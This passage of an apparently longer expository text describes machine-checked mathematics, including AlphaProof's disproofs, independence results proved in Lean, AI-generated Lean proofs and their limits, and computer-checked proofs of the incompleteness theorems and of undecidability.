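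Hubert and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that they turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements to train Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Each training attempt tried to either prove or disprove a statement.

Disproofs also help when a problem asks for an answer, because they can rule out wrong guesses. AlphaProof solved a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down. Taking α = 1 and n = 2 disproves the natural guess "all whole numbers", because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. The right answer is the even whole numbers, and AlphaProof also had to prove this.

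For other statements, the quickest refutation is a small table that defines a counterexample. In 2024 Terence Tao started a project to determine which of 4,694 laws about a single operation imply which others, about 22 million questions in all. One is whether every commutative operation is associative. On the set {0, 1}, let x∘y be 0 if both x and y are 1, and 1 otherwise. This operation is commutative, but (0∘0)∘1 = 0 and 0∘(0∘1) = 1. Finite tables like this refuted most of the false implications. Some false implications hold for every operation on a finite set, so the participants needed infinite counterexamples. They checked the answers in Lean.

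If a statement is independent of the axioms, a search for both a proof and a disproof never ends. The continuum hypothesis, for example, is independent of ZFC. But we can also look for a proof of a different statement, "ZFC does not prove the continuum hypothesis". In 2020, Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn published Lean proofs of this and of the fact that ZFC does not refute the hypothesis.

Lean can prove results like these because its axioms are stronger than ZFC. According to Carneiro, Lean is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent with any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes that ZFC cannot prove to exist. An AI prover that works in Lean can therefore confirm that many sentences are independent of PA. Unless Lean is inconsistent, there must still be some independent sentences it cannot confirm, by the construction used against the ZFC detector.

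### Proofs of millions of lines

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), AI wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines.

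Mathematicians had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so a proof certainly existed, and the AI had long texts to guide it. Without such guidance, a faster computer helps very little. In our sixteen-symbol alphabet, a computer a million times faster can search all texts up to a length only about five symbols greater in the same time. AI provers have succeeded by finding promising texts instead of trying them all. This lets them confirm far more provable statements than before, but a failed search, however long, still doesn't show that no proof exists.

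A successful proof search shows only that the formal statement is provable. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine OpenAI's result that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The formal theorem can be correct while the written argument remains unchecked. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem. A person can still compare one formal statement and its definitions with the theorem in a paper.

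OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, treats Lean code as valuable evidence but recommends some tests first when AI has written the code. According to the post, nobody has yet carried out these tests systematically for the OpenAI papers.

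### Computer-checked proofs of the limits

People have also used proof assistants to check theorems about the limits of provers. In 1984, Robert Boyer and J Moore published a computer-checked proof that the halting problem is undecidable. In his 1986 thesis, Natarajan Shankar used their prover to check the first incompleteness theorem for a theory of finite sets.

Russell O'Connor checked Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem in Coq (now called Rocq) and published the proof in 2005. His theorem covers the consistent extensions of a weak arithmetic much like Q, provided that a program can recognise their axioms in a suitable way. He also proved in Coq that PA is consistent, so the incompleteness of PA follows without further assumptions.

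In 2013, Paulson finished the first computer-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem, using Isabelle. He worked with *hereditarily finite* sets, which are finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on. He could code formulas and proofs directly as such sets, so he did not have to develop inside the formal theory the number theory about remainders that we needed to describe a machine's run in PA.

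In Coq without extra axioms, every definable function from numbers to numbers is computable. Forster, Dominik Kirst and Gert Smolka used this in 2019 to check that pure first-order logic is undecidable, without describing Turing machines. Kirst and Hermes did the same for PA. They translated each Diophantine equation into a sentence that PA proves exactly when the equation has a solution, and relied on the result that no program can decide which equations have solutions.

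Forster, Kirst and Smolka also proved that, in Coq's logic, Post's theorem about listing a set and its complement is equivalent to *Markov's principle*, which states that a search ends if it cannot run forever. Coq's logic doesn't prove this principle, because a proof that a search cannot run forever doesn't by itself establish when it will stop. Bernays had raised a similar objection to Church's reasoning in 1936.

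The Lean library *Foundation* contains proofs of both incompleteness theorems, and Mathlib contains a proof that the halting problem is undecidable. In 2025 Eric Vergo asked whether one could also use Lean to prove that Lean's own type checking is undecidable. Carneiro answered that his construction with accessible numbers would not be too hard to formalise. One would also have to show that definitional equality can simulate any machine's run, and that f(0) and 0 differ when the machine never halts, which he called "a very hard theorem".
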